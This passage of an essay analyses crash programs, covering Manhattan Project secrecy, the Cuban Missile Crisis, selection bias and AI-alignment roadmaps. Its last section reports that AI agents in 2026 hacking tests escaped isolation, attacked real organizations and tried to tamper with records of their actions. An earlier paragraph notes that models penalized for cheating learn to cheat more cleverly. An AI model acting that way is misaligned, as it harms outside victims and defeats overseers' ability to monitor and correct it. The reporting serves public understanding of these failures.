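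Kennedy also had trouble following and controlling his own forces. On 24 October he ordered the Navy to stop Soviet ships that had already turned back, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Reports from surveillance planes took hours to reach the White House. That day he also agreed to let the Navy force Soviet submarines to the surface. On 27 October American ships dropped warning charges near one without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo.

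That same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without Moscow's approval, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace near Alaska. Neither leader could improve distant crews' communications or retrain them in less than two weeks.

The agreements that might make another crisis less dangerous took months:

| Result | Date | Time after 28 October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| The United States ends the blockade | 20 November 1962 | 23 days |
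| American crews finish removing the missiles from Turkey | April 1963 | About six months |
| The two governments agree on a hotline | 20 June 1963 | 235 days |
| Ministers sign the partial test ban treaty | 5 August 1963 | 281 days |

The hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, opened on 30 August. During the crisis the leaders had relied on ambassadors, radio broadcasts and cables that took hours. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Test ban talks had begun in 1958 and were still going on when the crisis started, so the work behind the treaty took longer than nine months.

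### Whether deliberation deserves the credit

Robert Kennedy presented the ExComm as a model for advising a president. He believed debate was the best way to judge opinions and even facts. President Kennedy invited people of different ranks and views, and the outsiders made officials defend their positions. By contrast, no senior official had spoken out against the plan for the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

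The first three days are good evidence for this view. McNamara turned one piece of a bombing plan into an alternative, and Robert Kennedy's questions exposed the alternative's main weakness before the president adopted it. The discussion also gave people time to estimate the flights and deaths that a supposedly limited strike might involve.

It is harder to credit the group for the second week. Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962* describes the ExComm as losing influence once the crisis became public and private negotiations began. If the president had followed the majority on 27 October, he would have refused the trade. Schlesinger's *Foreword* (1999) to the memoir quotes a memorandum that Robert Kennedy dictated in November 1962 about the 10 or 12 participants. Kennedy said that if any of half a dozen of them had been president, the world would very likely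 have been "plunged into catastrophic war." By his account, then, the debate was safe only because of who made the final decision.

The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* argues that Kennedy's former aides turned the episode into a celebration of wise leadership, sometimes by knowingly deceiving readers. Luck mattered too. If the submarine's officers had fired their nuclear torpedo, historians might now call the ExComm a disastrous failure, even though its meetings would have been the same. The deliberation probably lowered the risk of war by replacing an immediate attack with a blockade. The secret concession then gave Khrushchev a reason to settle before another accident.

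Kennedy could choose, change his mind and bargain within thirteen days because other people had prepared his options beforehand and nothing had to be invented. On the first evening, Taylor told him that the military had a war plan to take Cuba with a quarter of a million Americans. LeMay said on 19 October that the Air Force had had its strike plan "for some time" and could attack in two days. The Navy had the ships for a blockade, and the missiles that Kennedy offered to remove were already in Turkey.

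## Secrecy and compartmentalization under a deadline

President Kennedy and his advisers could argue about the missiles in Cuba for six days before he announced the blockade, because hardly anyone outside the group knew the missiles were there. Leaders of crash programs often want secrecy too, because a public dispute could slow or stop their work and because they want to protect a lead over a rival. But when people can't discuss their work, others can't help with it or catch their mistakes, and two teams may solve the same problem without knowing it. The atomic bomb project offers evidence for both views, because its leaders applied strict rules at most sites and looser ones at Los Alamos.

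### Groves's rule and the exception at Los Alamos

General Groves ran the project by compartmentalization, giving workers only the information they needed for their own tasks. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without his permission, and workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, explains that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many critical parts. Most of the project's employees built or ran plants, and a welder could do the job without knowing what the plant made.

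Groves first wanted Los Alamos to be a military laboratory with the scientists in uniform, but many of the people Oppenheimer was recruiting refused. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes the rules Oppenheimer set by June 1943, which let staff read any document that would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. He did not regulate conversation, though he urged people to think before they spoke. The laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the project, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, though Los Alamos needed this information. In *Documents from Restricted Data*, the historian Alex Wellerstein calls Oppenheimer's rules a middle ground between Groves's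 system and the free exchange most scientists wanted.

In return, the scientists accepted tight limits on outside contact. Two fences surrounded the technical area, censors read personal mail, and until autumn 1944 residents could leave the immediate area only in emergencies. Security inside the fences was looser. Patrols confiscated about thirty unlocked documents a week, and Richard Feynman, then a young theorist, recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* teaching himself to open his colleagues' safes.

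Feynman also took over a group that used punched-card machines to calculate the force of the explosion. Its members were bright young men with engineering ability whom the Army had sent to Los Alamos without telling them why. They had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got special permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for. After that, they invented better methods, worked nights without supervision and finished nine problems in three months.

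That is nine times the earlier rate, but other things had changed too. The previous leader had stopped supervising and was using the machines to print tables the laboratory already had. The group also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Nobody can separate these effects now, but people plausibly find better methods when they know what their numbers mean.

### The uranium at Oak Ridge

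At Oak Ridge, compartmentalization put lives at risk. Most of the workers learning to purify enriched uranium there did not know what it was for. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring the uranium-235 in their samples, but the workers kept getting the measurements wrong. Emilio Segrè, a Los Alamos physicist, insisted on going to see for himself, over the Army's objections.

Feynman recounts that Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, and had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. In solution, perhaps a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction and kill people nearby with radiation.

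Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe amounts of uranium, and Feynman flew to Oak Ridge with the results. He found further dangers, such as boxes of uranium stored on both sides of the same wall. An officer told him to give the staff rules without explaining the physics. Feynman answered that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel in charge thought for five minutes and let him explain. Oak Ridge then set up its own groups to do the calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plant.

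Feynman told this story about thirty years later, with himself as its hero, so some details may be embellished. But the danger was real. In 1958, enriched uranium solution collected in a drum at Oak Ridge and started a chain reaction that exposed eight workers to radiation. Feynman's argument about rules is also sound. A rule covers only the situations its author has thought of, but someone who knows why two boxes must stay apart can see that a thin wall between them may not help.

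### Szilard's eighteen months

Leo Szilard, the physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months (Leviero, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*). His best guess was that the United States could have had a bomb by about the spring of 1944.

He had made the same complaint during the war in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), notes for a talk with the government's chief science administrator. His main example began in autumn 1940, when officials barred groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely. At Columbia University, Szilard and Enrico Fermi were studying fission while Harold Urey worked on separating isotopes. Szilard and Fermi had made the necessary measurements, but they had too little contact with Urey to realize that separated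 uranium-235 could make a bomb small enough to use. British physicists, who could discuss both subjects with one another, realized this, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

The example is persuasive because the British reached the answer that the Americans missed. But it accounts for only about nine months of delay, and having the idea earlier would not necessarily have meant building the factories earlier. In his notes, Szilard blames other delays on a shortage of money before 1942 and on an engineering contractor that was not up to the job, which he says caused a four-month delay. He was also too pessimistic about the engineering. He gave both the gaseous diffusion plant and the plutonium reactors about even odds of working, and both worked.

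Compartmentalization also caused some duplicated work. Szilard testified that American scientists could not discuss plutonium production with their Canadian colleagues, and that the Canadians then developed a better process themselves. The physicist Philip Abelson developed thermal diffusion for the Navy and had little contact with the Army's project. Oppenheimer did not realize until the spring of 1944 that the method could help the plants at Oak Ridge. The estimate of an eighteen-month delay is an angry participant's guess, but a delay of some months is likely.

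### What rivals learned anyway

Szilard did not object to secrecy in general. Since 1939 he had been urging physicists to stop publishing anything that might help Germany. Ord records how several such secrets fared:

| Information | What happened to it | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| A chain reaction is possible | A French team ignored Szilard and published in March and April 1939 | German officials held a secret meeting on 29 April and started a project |
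| Graphite works in a reactor | Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish | German scientists trusted a faulty measurement and relied on scarce heavy water |
| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | Americans kept it secret from May 1940 | German scientists worked it out by July; Soviet scientists learned it from spies in 1943 |
| The United States is working on a bomb | American physicists stopped publishing | Soviet scientists noticed the missing names |
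| By-products can choke a reactor | Officials cut one sentence from the second release of a 1945 report | Soviet readers compared the two releases |

Graphite is the best example of successful secrecy, but it is doubtful that secrecy deserves the credit, because Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans apparently overlooked it.

In his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025), Groves says he had a rule against publishing anything that might attract attention to the project. The sudden lack of publications attracted attention anyway. Ord says the Soviets noticed it in 1940, though the best-known case came in 1942, when the physicist Georgy Flyorov saw the gap in the journals and wrote to Stalin. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided this.

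The Soviet Union learned far more from spies than it could have learned from missing names. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, sent Moscow a summary of Britain's report on how to build a bomb, at about the time American scientists learned of the report. By the end of the war Soviet scientists may have had 10,000 pages of stolen material, which historians often estimate saved them one to two years. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, gave the Soviets the design of the implosion bomb, and neither knew that the other was a spy.

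Much of the Soviet espionage did not depend on Oppenheimer's open colloquium. Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in March 1943, before the colloquium existed. David Greenglass, who gave the Soviets details of the explosive lenses, was a machinist, and the colloquium excluded technicians. Other spies worked at Oak Ridge and in Canada. Fuchs might have had less to pass on under stricter rules, though his own work would still have taught him a good deal.

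Compartments reduce how much a rival learns from leaks without making a leak less likely. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away. If 3,000 people know a whole design, the chance that at least one betrays it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 95 percent. If they are instead divided into 30 groups of 100, each knowing one part, the chance that somebody talks is still 95 percent, but each part has a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of staying secret, and the rival gets about three parts on average. This helps a lot against a rival that needs the whole design, but only a little against one that already has a program and is stuck on a few points.

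### Hiding the project from Congress

According to Wellerstein, the project's leaders thought Germany probably couldn't stop the American bomb even if it learned of the work, but Congress could, by cutting funding or forcing a public debate. In February 1945 Representative Albert Engel threatened to attack the budget and air the rumors he had heard unless officials told him what the project was. The Secretary of War refused, and Engel gave in. This is fairly direct evidence that secrecy prevented a dispute that might have slowed the work.

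Secrecy also meant that few people could ask whether the work was going well. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, Groves recalled a superior who never asked about his difficulties in developing the barrier for the gaseous diffusion plant, the project's largest expense. Groves found this convenient but said that nobody in the superior's position should have given him so much freedom.

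### A race that Germany had not entered

The project's scientists believed they were racing Germany. Feynman refused to join, then changed his mind within minutes at the thought of Hitler getting the bomb first. But German leaders decided against a full bomb program in 1942, mainly because they expected it to take too long to affect the war. Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* states that by the end of that year they had judged a bomb unlikely to succeed. Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog describes the remaining work as modest reactor research, with no rush to produce a weapon.

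In February 1944, Szilard still thought German physicists might have produced large amounts of uranium-235 by some better method. Preston (2017) writes that the Allies did not know there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered, but some people knew earlier. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that convinced its chief scientist that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, heard at about that time that Germany had no bomb program, and resigned. Officials asked him not to tell his colleagues why.

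Some critics conclude that the scientists brought nuclear weapons into the world years early because they mistakenly believed Germany was racing to build them. Germany wasn't racing, but secrecy was only part of the reason the Allies didn't know. Ord finds it puzzling that Britain and the United States spied so little on the German program while going to great lengths to sabotage its heavy water supply. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that Britain had a strong hint that Germany wasn't racing by the summer of 1942, when a Norwegian informant reported that heavy water was going to only two addresses, one of them an academic institute. This is weak evidence, because much of the American uranium research was also at universities that summer.

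Better intelligence in 1942 could not have ruled out a later German decision to pursue a bomb, either. American secrecy may have helped prevent a real race. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is poor evidence that the secrecy worked, since German officials may have heard of the project and not believed it. But Soviet leaders expanded their program after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, and German leaders might have done the same if they had known how much the Americans were spending.

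Fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1942 but much less so by the end of 1944. Secrecy kept most of the people who had joined the project out of that fear from learning that the threat had gone. The project might have continued even if they had known, as it did after Germany surrendered in May 1945, but more of them could have left, as Rotblat did.

### Decrypts and the coronavirus genome

Secrecy from outsiders mattered even more in codebreaking, where one disclosure could undo years of work by prompting Germany to change its machines or procedures. A change could shut the codebreakers out for months, as one did in 1942. Britain therefore gave decrypts to only a small number of commanders. Before acting on one, a commander often had to create another apparent source for the information, such as by sending a reconnaissance plane where the enemy could see it. These precautions took time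 and wasted some opportunities, but Germany kept using Enigma until it surrendered. The Soviet Union still received some decrypts from Cairncross, who also worked for the codebreakers.

Compartmentalization within Bletchley Park was less useful. Turing had told the bombe's engineers too little. Gordon Welchman later recalled working out a method with perforated sheets in the autumn of 1939, then learning that colleagues down the road were already making them.

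A crash program needs to keep its secrets only until it finishes, but Britain kept its codebreakers silent about the machines until the 1970s, long after the wartime deadline had passed. It had a motive, since other countries still used rotor ciphers. A declassification committee described in an article by the Los Alamos physicist Manley doubted that hiding scientific information could help national security in the long term.

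The coronavirus genome is the opposite case, because nobody gained from keeping it secret. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had the sequence by 5 January 2020, but Chinese authorities had told laboratories not to publish without permission. His Australian colleague Edward Holmes posted it online on 11 January. Moderna's vaccine design was ready two days later, and that day the World Health Organization published a Berlin group's test for the virus. Companies did not have to sequence the virus themselves or negotiate for the data, and publishing the sequence could not affect how the virus behaved.

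Even the six days before publication may have been expensive. By D'Souza and colleagues' figure of $120 billion a month, the United States would have gained about $24 billion if every later date had come six days earlier.

### Walls around a project and walls inside it

On the whole, these cases suggest that keeping a project secret from outsiders does less harm than keeping its own members from sharing information. Compartmentalization led to Szilard's missed calculation, the Oak Ridge hazard and Welchman's duplicated work. Los Alamos kept its work secret from outsiders but let its scientists talk to each other, and it still changed its bomb design and tested the new one within a year.

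Much of this evidence, though, comes from scientists who disliked Groves's rules. The successes of the spies Fuchs and Hall are well known, but if compartmentalization stopped another spy, we would not have heard about it. Secrecy between teams also did little harm where jobs did not affect one another, as in most of the construction work. Secrecy between the project and the outside world can do great harm if it hides the fact that the reason for hurrying has gone.

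Secrecy helped these programs when a rival could have used the information and when people whose work overlapped could still talk to each other. It also required someone with full access, and no stake in continuing the program, to keep checking that the rival was real, and the bomb project had no such person.

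## Which cases get chosen, and how that biases the lesson

People know about Groves's quarrels with his scientists largely because the atomic bomb worked. Its success gave participants a reason to write memoirs and historians a reason to interview them. A crash program that quietly misses its deadline is rarely written about in such detail, and people looking for lessons decades later may never hear of it. This makes crash programs look more successful than they are, and it can also mislead people about why the successful ones worked.

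### How forgotten failures change the count

Suppose that governments have run 40 crash programs, of which 12 succeeded and 28 failed, and that people remember 80 percent of the successes but only 10 percent of the failures.

| | Programs | Share remembered | Number remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 12 | 80% | 9.6 |
| Failed | 28 | 10% | 2.8 |
| Total | 40 | | 12.4 |

Counting only the remembered programs gives a success rate of 9.6/12.4, or 77 percent, when the true rate is 30 percent. The figure is wrong even if historians described every remembered program accurately. Collecting more cases in the same way doesn't correct the error, because 400 programs would also give 77 percent.

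The error follows a simple rule. Forgetting multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by the ratio of the two memory rates, which is eight here. The same rule can be run backwards. Of the eight famous cases from the Enigma blackout to the Cuban Missile Crisis, six reached their main goal, and officials halted the other two, polio and swine flu. That is a success rate of 75 percent, but the true rate for programs like these depends on how many failures people have forgotten:

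| How much likelier people are to remember a success | True success rate if the remembered rate is 75% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 75% |
| 2 times | 60% |
| 4 times | 43% |
| 8 times | 27% |
| 20 times | 13% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The ratio also varies with the kind of failure, since a scandal such as the swine flu program may be better known than many successes. Writers sometimes add a few notorious failures on purpose, which raises the share of failures among the cases they choose.

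### Geddes on choosing cases by their outcome

Even someone who doesn't care about success rates can get the wrong explanation for success by studying only successes. The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed this in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), using a theory about economic growth. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies: Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers and unions, so many of the scholars concluded that controlling labor helps an economy grow.

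Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how far they restricted unions and strikes, and compared the scores with growth from 1960 to 1982. In the full sample, differences in repression accounted for only 7 percent of the differences in growth, and countries that repressed labor more tended to grow slightly more slowly. Slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often as fast-growing ones. She cautioned that such a simple test could not disprove the theory that repressing labor speeds growth, but the pattern that had made the theory look convincing did not appear in the full sample.

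The 40 imaginary programs can show the same mistake. Suppose 9 of the 12 successes had generous funding. A historian who studies only successes sees that three-quarters of them were well funded and may conclude that money was decisive. But suppose 21 of the 28 failures were also well funded. Then the success rate was 30 percent both with generous funding (9 of 30) and without it (3 of 10), so money made no difference in this example.

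People can select for success without meaning to. When Geddes looked only at East Asia, repression seemed to explain 56 percent of the differences in growth. But East Asian economies grew unusually fast, so choosing that region came close to choosing by outcome. Picking crash programs with good archives or famous leaders creates the same problem, because success helps produce both.

A study's end date matters too. Geddes's example is an essay by the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that Chileans would eventually learn to bring inflation under control. His data ended in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and prices later rose faster than ever. Moving the end date of a polio vaccine study from 12 April to 7 May 1955 would change the outcome it reported from a triumph to a disaster.

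*Insights and Pitfalls*, a later review of this debate, argues that selection bias should worry researchers even if they don't want to generalize. Explaining why one program succeeded means claiming that it would have gone worse without some feature, and the best check on that claim is usually a program that lacked the feature.

### Programs that missed their goals

Several large programs with public deadlines belong beside the successes.

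| Program | Goal | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US war on cancer, 1971 | The "conquest of cancer" | 1976, in a House resolution of 1970; the 1971 law set no date | The death rate, adjusted for age, rose until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third |
| US synthetic fuels program, 1980 | 500,000 barrels a day of substitutes for oil, then 2 million | 1987 and 1992 | Only a handful of plants; Congress voted to close the program in 1985 |
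| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language | About ten years | Working prototypes, but no such conversation and little commercial use |
| US Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983 | Machine intelligence | About ten years | Not achieved |
| US forecast of an AIDS vaccine, 1984 | A vaccine ready for testing | About 1986 | First US trial in people in 1987; no licensed vaccine by late 2026 |

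These programs missed their goals for different reasons. Engineers already knew how to make fuel from coal, but oil prices fell and the country no longer wanted to pay for it. The Japanese researchers built specialized machines while ordinary computers were quickly becoming cheaper and faster. Cancer turned out to be many diseases whose biology nobody understood well in 1971. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein thinks it may be unfair to call the war on cancer a failure, since doctors can now treat many cancers and researchers learned a great deal. All five programs are well known, so the list leaves out forgotten failures.

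The AIDS forecast is the most useful of the five because the same official made two predictions on the same day. On 23 April 1984 Health Secretary Margaret Heckler announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and a way to grow the virus in bulk. In her statement, which the health official McGinnis (1984) sent to colleagues, she hoped that a blood test would be widely available within about six months and a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". *Background on AIDS Virus* (1984), a government briefing paper of the same date, said more firmly that a vaccine "should be ready" for clinical testing within two years.

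Regulators licensed the blood test in March 1985, after about ten months. A vaccine took more than three years to reach its first American trial, and none has worked well enough to license. The test only had to detect the body's reaction to a virus that laboratories could now grow, but a vaccine had to produce a reaction that protects people, and nobody knew what that would be. The science journalist Judith Randal doubted the forecast at the time, according to MIT Technology Review. Heckler later recalled asking Robert Gallo, the government's leading AIDS researcher, who told her two years. In an interview quoted by National History Day, a student history program, she called the forecast "totally incorrect".

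People often remember Margaret Heckler as having promised a finished AIDS vaccine. Apple (2024), in *The Cause of Aids*, says she announced that one might be coming soon and was "woefully wrong". She actually spoke of having a vaccine ready for testing, and she was wrong about that by a little over a year. A program can count as a near miss or a complete failure depending on which version of its goal people use.

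### Comparing attempts at the same goal

One way to reduce the bias is to study everyone who attempted the same thing. Ord does this with the atomic bomb, which five major powers worked on during the Second World War.

| Country | Government commitment | Steps it missed or reached late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from September 1942 | Overlooked the need for fast neutrons for two years | Bomb in 1945 |
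| Britain | Moderate from 1940 | Measured graphite wrongly | Joined the American project |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939 | Measured graphite wrongly; found the best reactor layout only in February 1945 | No bomb |
| Soviet Union | Cut back in 1941, moderate from 1943 | Short of uranium; missed the best reactor layout until spies helped | Bomb in 1949 |
| Japan | Moderate from 1941, with about 100 researchers | Short of uranium | No bomb |

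The idea of using fast neutrons in an atomic bomb looks easy in hindsight. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of its uranium had split, but slow neutrons seemed the natural choice because they split uranium-235 more readily. British physicists explained the need for fast neutrons to the Americans. Soviet physicists also worked it out, but the Germans apparently never did.

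The comparison rules out some popular explanations. Germany had a secret project by the spring of 1939, so an early start was not enough. Soviet physicists saw a problem that the Americans had missed, so good theory was not enough either. The United States stood out for how much it committed, about 0.4 percent of national output at its peak. But it also had refugee scientists, plenty of uranium and factories that no enemy could bomb, and we can't tell from one success in five attempts which of these advantages mattered most. The attempts also weren't independent, because Britain shared its results with the United States, and the Soviet Union stole from both.

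Failures inside a successful program are another source of evidence, because its archives usually preserve them. BP tried five other methods at Macondo before the capping stack stopped the oil. U.S. regulators authorized only four of Warp Speed's six vaccines. Near misses, such as the recovery of the weather codebook from a sinking U-boat, are also informative, but a program that later succeeded contains only the ones it survived.

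The most thorough remedy is to decide which programs belong in the class before looking at how they ended. Geddes recommends identifying every case a theory should apply to and, if there are too many to study, choosing among them at random. For crash programs, a researcher might include every project for which a national government announced a technical goal and a date less than five years away. The list would have to come from budgets and newspapers of the time, since histories written later favor programs that mattered. The researcher would also need to define success in advance, because a program like Warp Speed, which met its date but not its target for doses, could otherwise be scored either way.

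### Levin and Maas on when a sprint can work

A count would still mix programs that had a reasonable chance with programs that had none. John-Clark Levin and Matthijs Maas proposed a way to tell them apart in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which examines when a government could use a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of thinking.

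Levin and Maas answer that money helps only once a field is mature enough to have a roadmap, a list of smaller problems that would together achieve the goal if solved. They argue that if the US government had spent 40 percent of national output on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission, so nobody could have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists could list the main tasks, and thousands of people could work on them at once. Levin and Maas call this property a problem's "surface area", and the period when a huge project could finish within a few years the "runway".

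The AIDS case fits this account well, because the blood test had a roadmap and the vaccine did not. The synthetic fuels program shows that a roadmap isn't enough. Levin and Maas themselves cite the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $100 million a year, as a sprint that began too early.

Their argument has its own selection problem. They expect large-scale engineering to achieve AGI partly because it worked in the most comparable precedents, and they name the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and two giant physics instruments. All five reached their goals, but the list leaves out the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress canceled in 1993 after its expected cost had risen to about $12 billion.

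Levin and Maas were writing about building AGI, but their six signs of a roadmap can also be applied to the safety problem of keeping very capable AI systems honest and under control. The comparison with the bomb is a matter of judgment:

| Sign of a roadmap | Atomic bomb, 1942 | Aligning very capable AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known sub-problems | Yes: enrichment, plutonium production, bomb design | No agreed list |
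| Predictable return on resources | Roughly | No |
| Money can replace scarce talent | For most of the work | Partly, through computing power and AI labor |
| Several approaches to try at once | Yes | Yes, but none is reliable |
| Fast feedback | For most components | For present systems, with gaps |
| Informed people act as if a roadmap exists | Yes | Not clearly |

Paul Christiano co-invented a standard method for training AI systems on human feedback and now leads the Alignment Research Center. In November 2026, he said he thinks better grading of AI systems' work will help for the next few generations of models (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the intelligence explosion, which people would not need to rely on if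 they had a list of the remaining steps.

Trying several weak approaches at once helps less if they share a weakness. The wartime routes to a bomb, for example, all needed uranium. Many alignment methods depend on people being able to tell good behavior from bad, so they share a weakness too. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that when developers penalize a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly. Researchers who then detect less cheating can't be sure that the model is cheating less.

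Some safety work passes the test. Engineers know how to find and patch software flaws, and manufacturers know how to make protective equipment, so more labor or money would produce more patches and more equipment. The central problem of alignment does not pass in 2026, though it might within a year or two, since physicists went from discovering fission to a workable plan in less than four years. But nobody can schedule such a discovery.

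### The Manhattan Project as a slogan

Politicians and commentators often call for a new Manhattan Project without asking whether the field is ready. Wellerstein searched a large collection of digitized books and found that phrases like "new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. By 2013 people were calling for Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and nutritional supplements.

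Many of the recent calls have been about AI. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI in 2024, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI. In his order, he called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. The program aims to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, objected that the Genesis Mission had 26 goals, compared with the Manhattan Project's one.

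The Washington Examiner opinion column *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) preferred the vaccine program as a model. It proposed that the government set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. Its author was "certain" that these measures would give the country, within a year, an AI system able to compress ten years of AI research into one. He pointed out that Warp Speed had produced vaccines in a year but mentioned no similar partnership that had failed. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (November 2026) urged the president to use the Genesis Mission to cure cancer before his term ends in January 2029, and called this "very doable". It did not mention that Congress had launched a campaign to conquer cancer 55 years earlier.

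The most relevant proposal for safety is the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). It calls for making the leading AI companies cooperate on safety research, building secure government data centers cut off from the internet, and training potentially dangerous models there so researchers could study how they fail. The proposal describes understanding of how AI systems could go wrong as "immature at best" and says large-scale testing would improve it. By Levin and Maas's standard, the program would be producing a roadmap rather than following one. It could be worth paying for, but the Manhattan Project is poor evidence that it would finish on time.

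In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina argued that the bomb project began with mature science and a clear goal, while AI researchers understood neither intelligence nor how to recognize AGI. They also thought that no AI effort had comparable funding, which is no longer true. Their objection about unclear goals has held up better, because no single test could show that an AI system is safe in the way that Trinity showed the bomb worked.

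Wellerstein objects mainly to what the slogan leaves out. Secrecy kept Congress out of the project. It also hid the budget's growth from an estimated $400 million to about $2 billion, and the bomb's change of purpose from deterring Germany to being used on Japan. He would accept another Manhattan Project only against a threat as grave as the feared Nazi bomb. Many people who worry about AI believe it poses such a threat, so his argument gives them reason to expect high costs and little public control, but not to stop.

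Gibbons finds the nuclear comparison useful as a warning about giving enormous responsibility to a few individuals, but notes that nuclear weapons have no equivalent of releasing a powerful model to the public. Li (2025), in *America’s Genesis Mission*, attributes the Manhattan Project's success to specific historical conditions. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, recommend the Apollo program instead, because it was public and civilian and its technology spread widely. Their point about openness is reasonable, but Apollo is another famous success, so it is no better evidence than the Manhattan Project of how often such projects work.

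### What a few successes can prove

Selection bias doesn't undermine a claim that something is possible under similar conditions, because one success proves it, however the case was found. Before 2020, the fastest new vaccine, for mumps, had taken about four years to develop. By that December, the Covid-19 vaccines had shown that four years was not a minimum. Similarly, one failure refutes a claim that some advantage guarantees success. Germany, for example, started early and still failed.

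Levin and Maas suggest that the possibility of a government sprint toward AGI is worth taking seriously even if nine out of ten such sprints are premature. That reasoning is sound for a government worried about a rival, which needs to know only that the rival might succeed. But a government that plans to rely on its own sprint for safety also needs to know how many sprints fail, and it cannot estimate that from a list of famous successes.

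## Pausing work to fix safety at AI companies in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training and testing to fix safety problems, then restarted within days or weeks. These pauses came before the window Cotra describes, but they are direct evidence of what AI companies can fix quickly. They are also too recent for anyone to have forgotten the failures. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, though, and both were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

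### The incidents behind the pauses

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability and had meant to keep them isolated. Chan and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents were working on the tests. The agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

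OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July and later let outsiders investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ajeya Cotra and another METR employee spent six days at OpenAI's offices with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

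The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations, in one case as early as April. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

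| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products | By 18 August |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One very large reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests | 28 August |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Security tests by AI agents | 1 October |
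| Anthropic, from 23 July | Tests of hacking ability | Most other work | By 31 August |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Other training | Mostly by 31 August |

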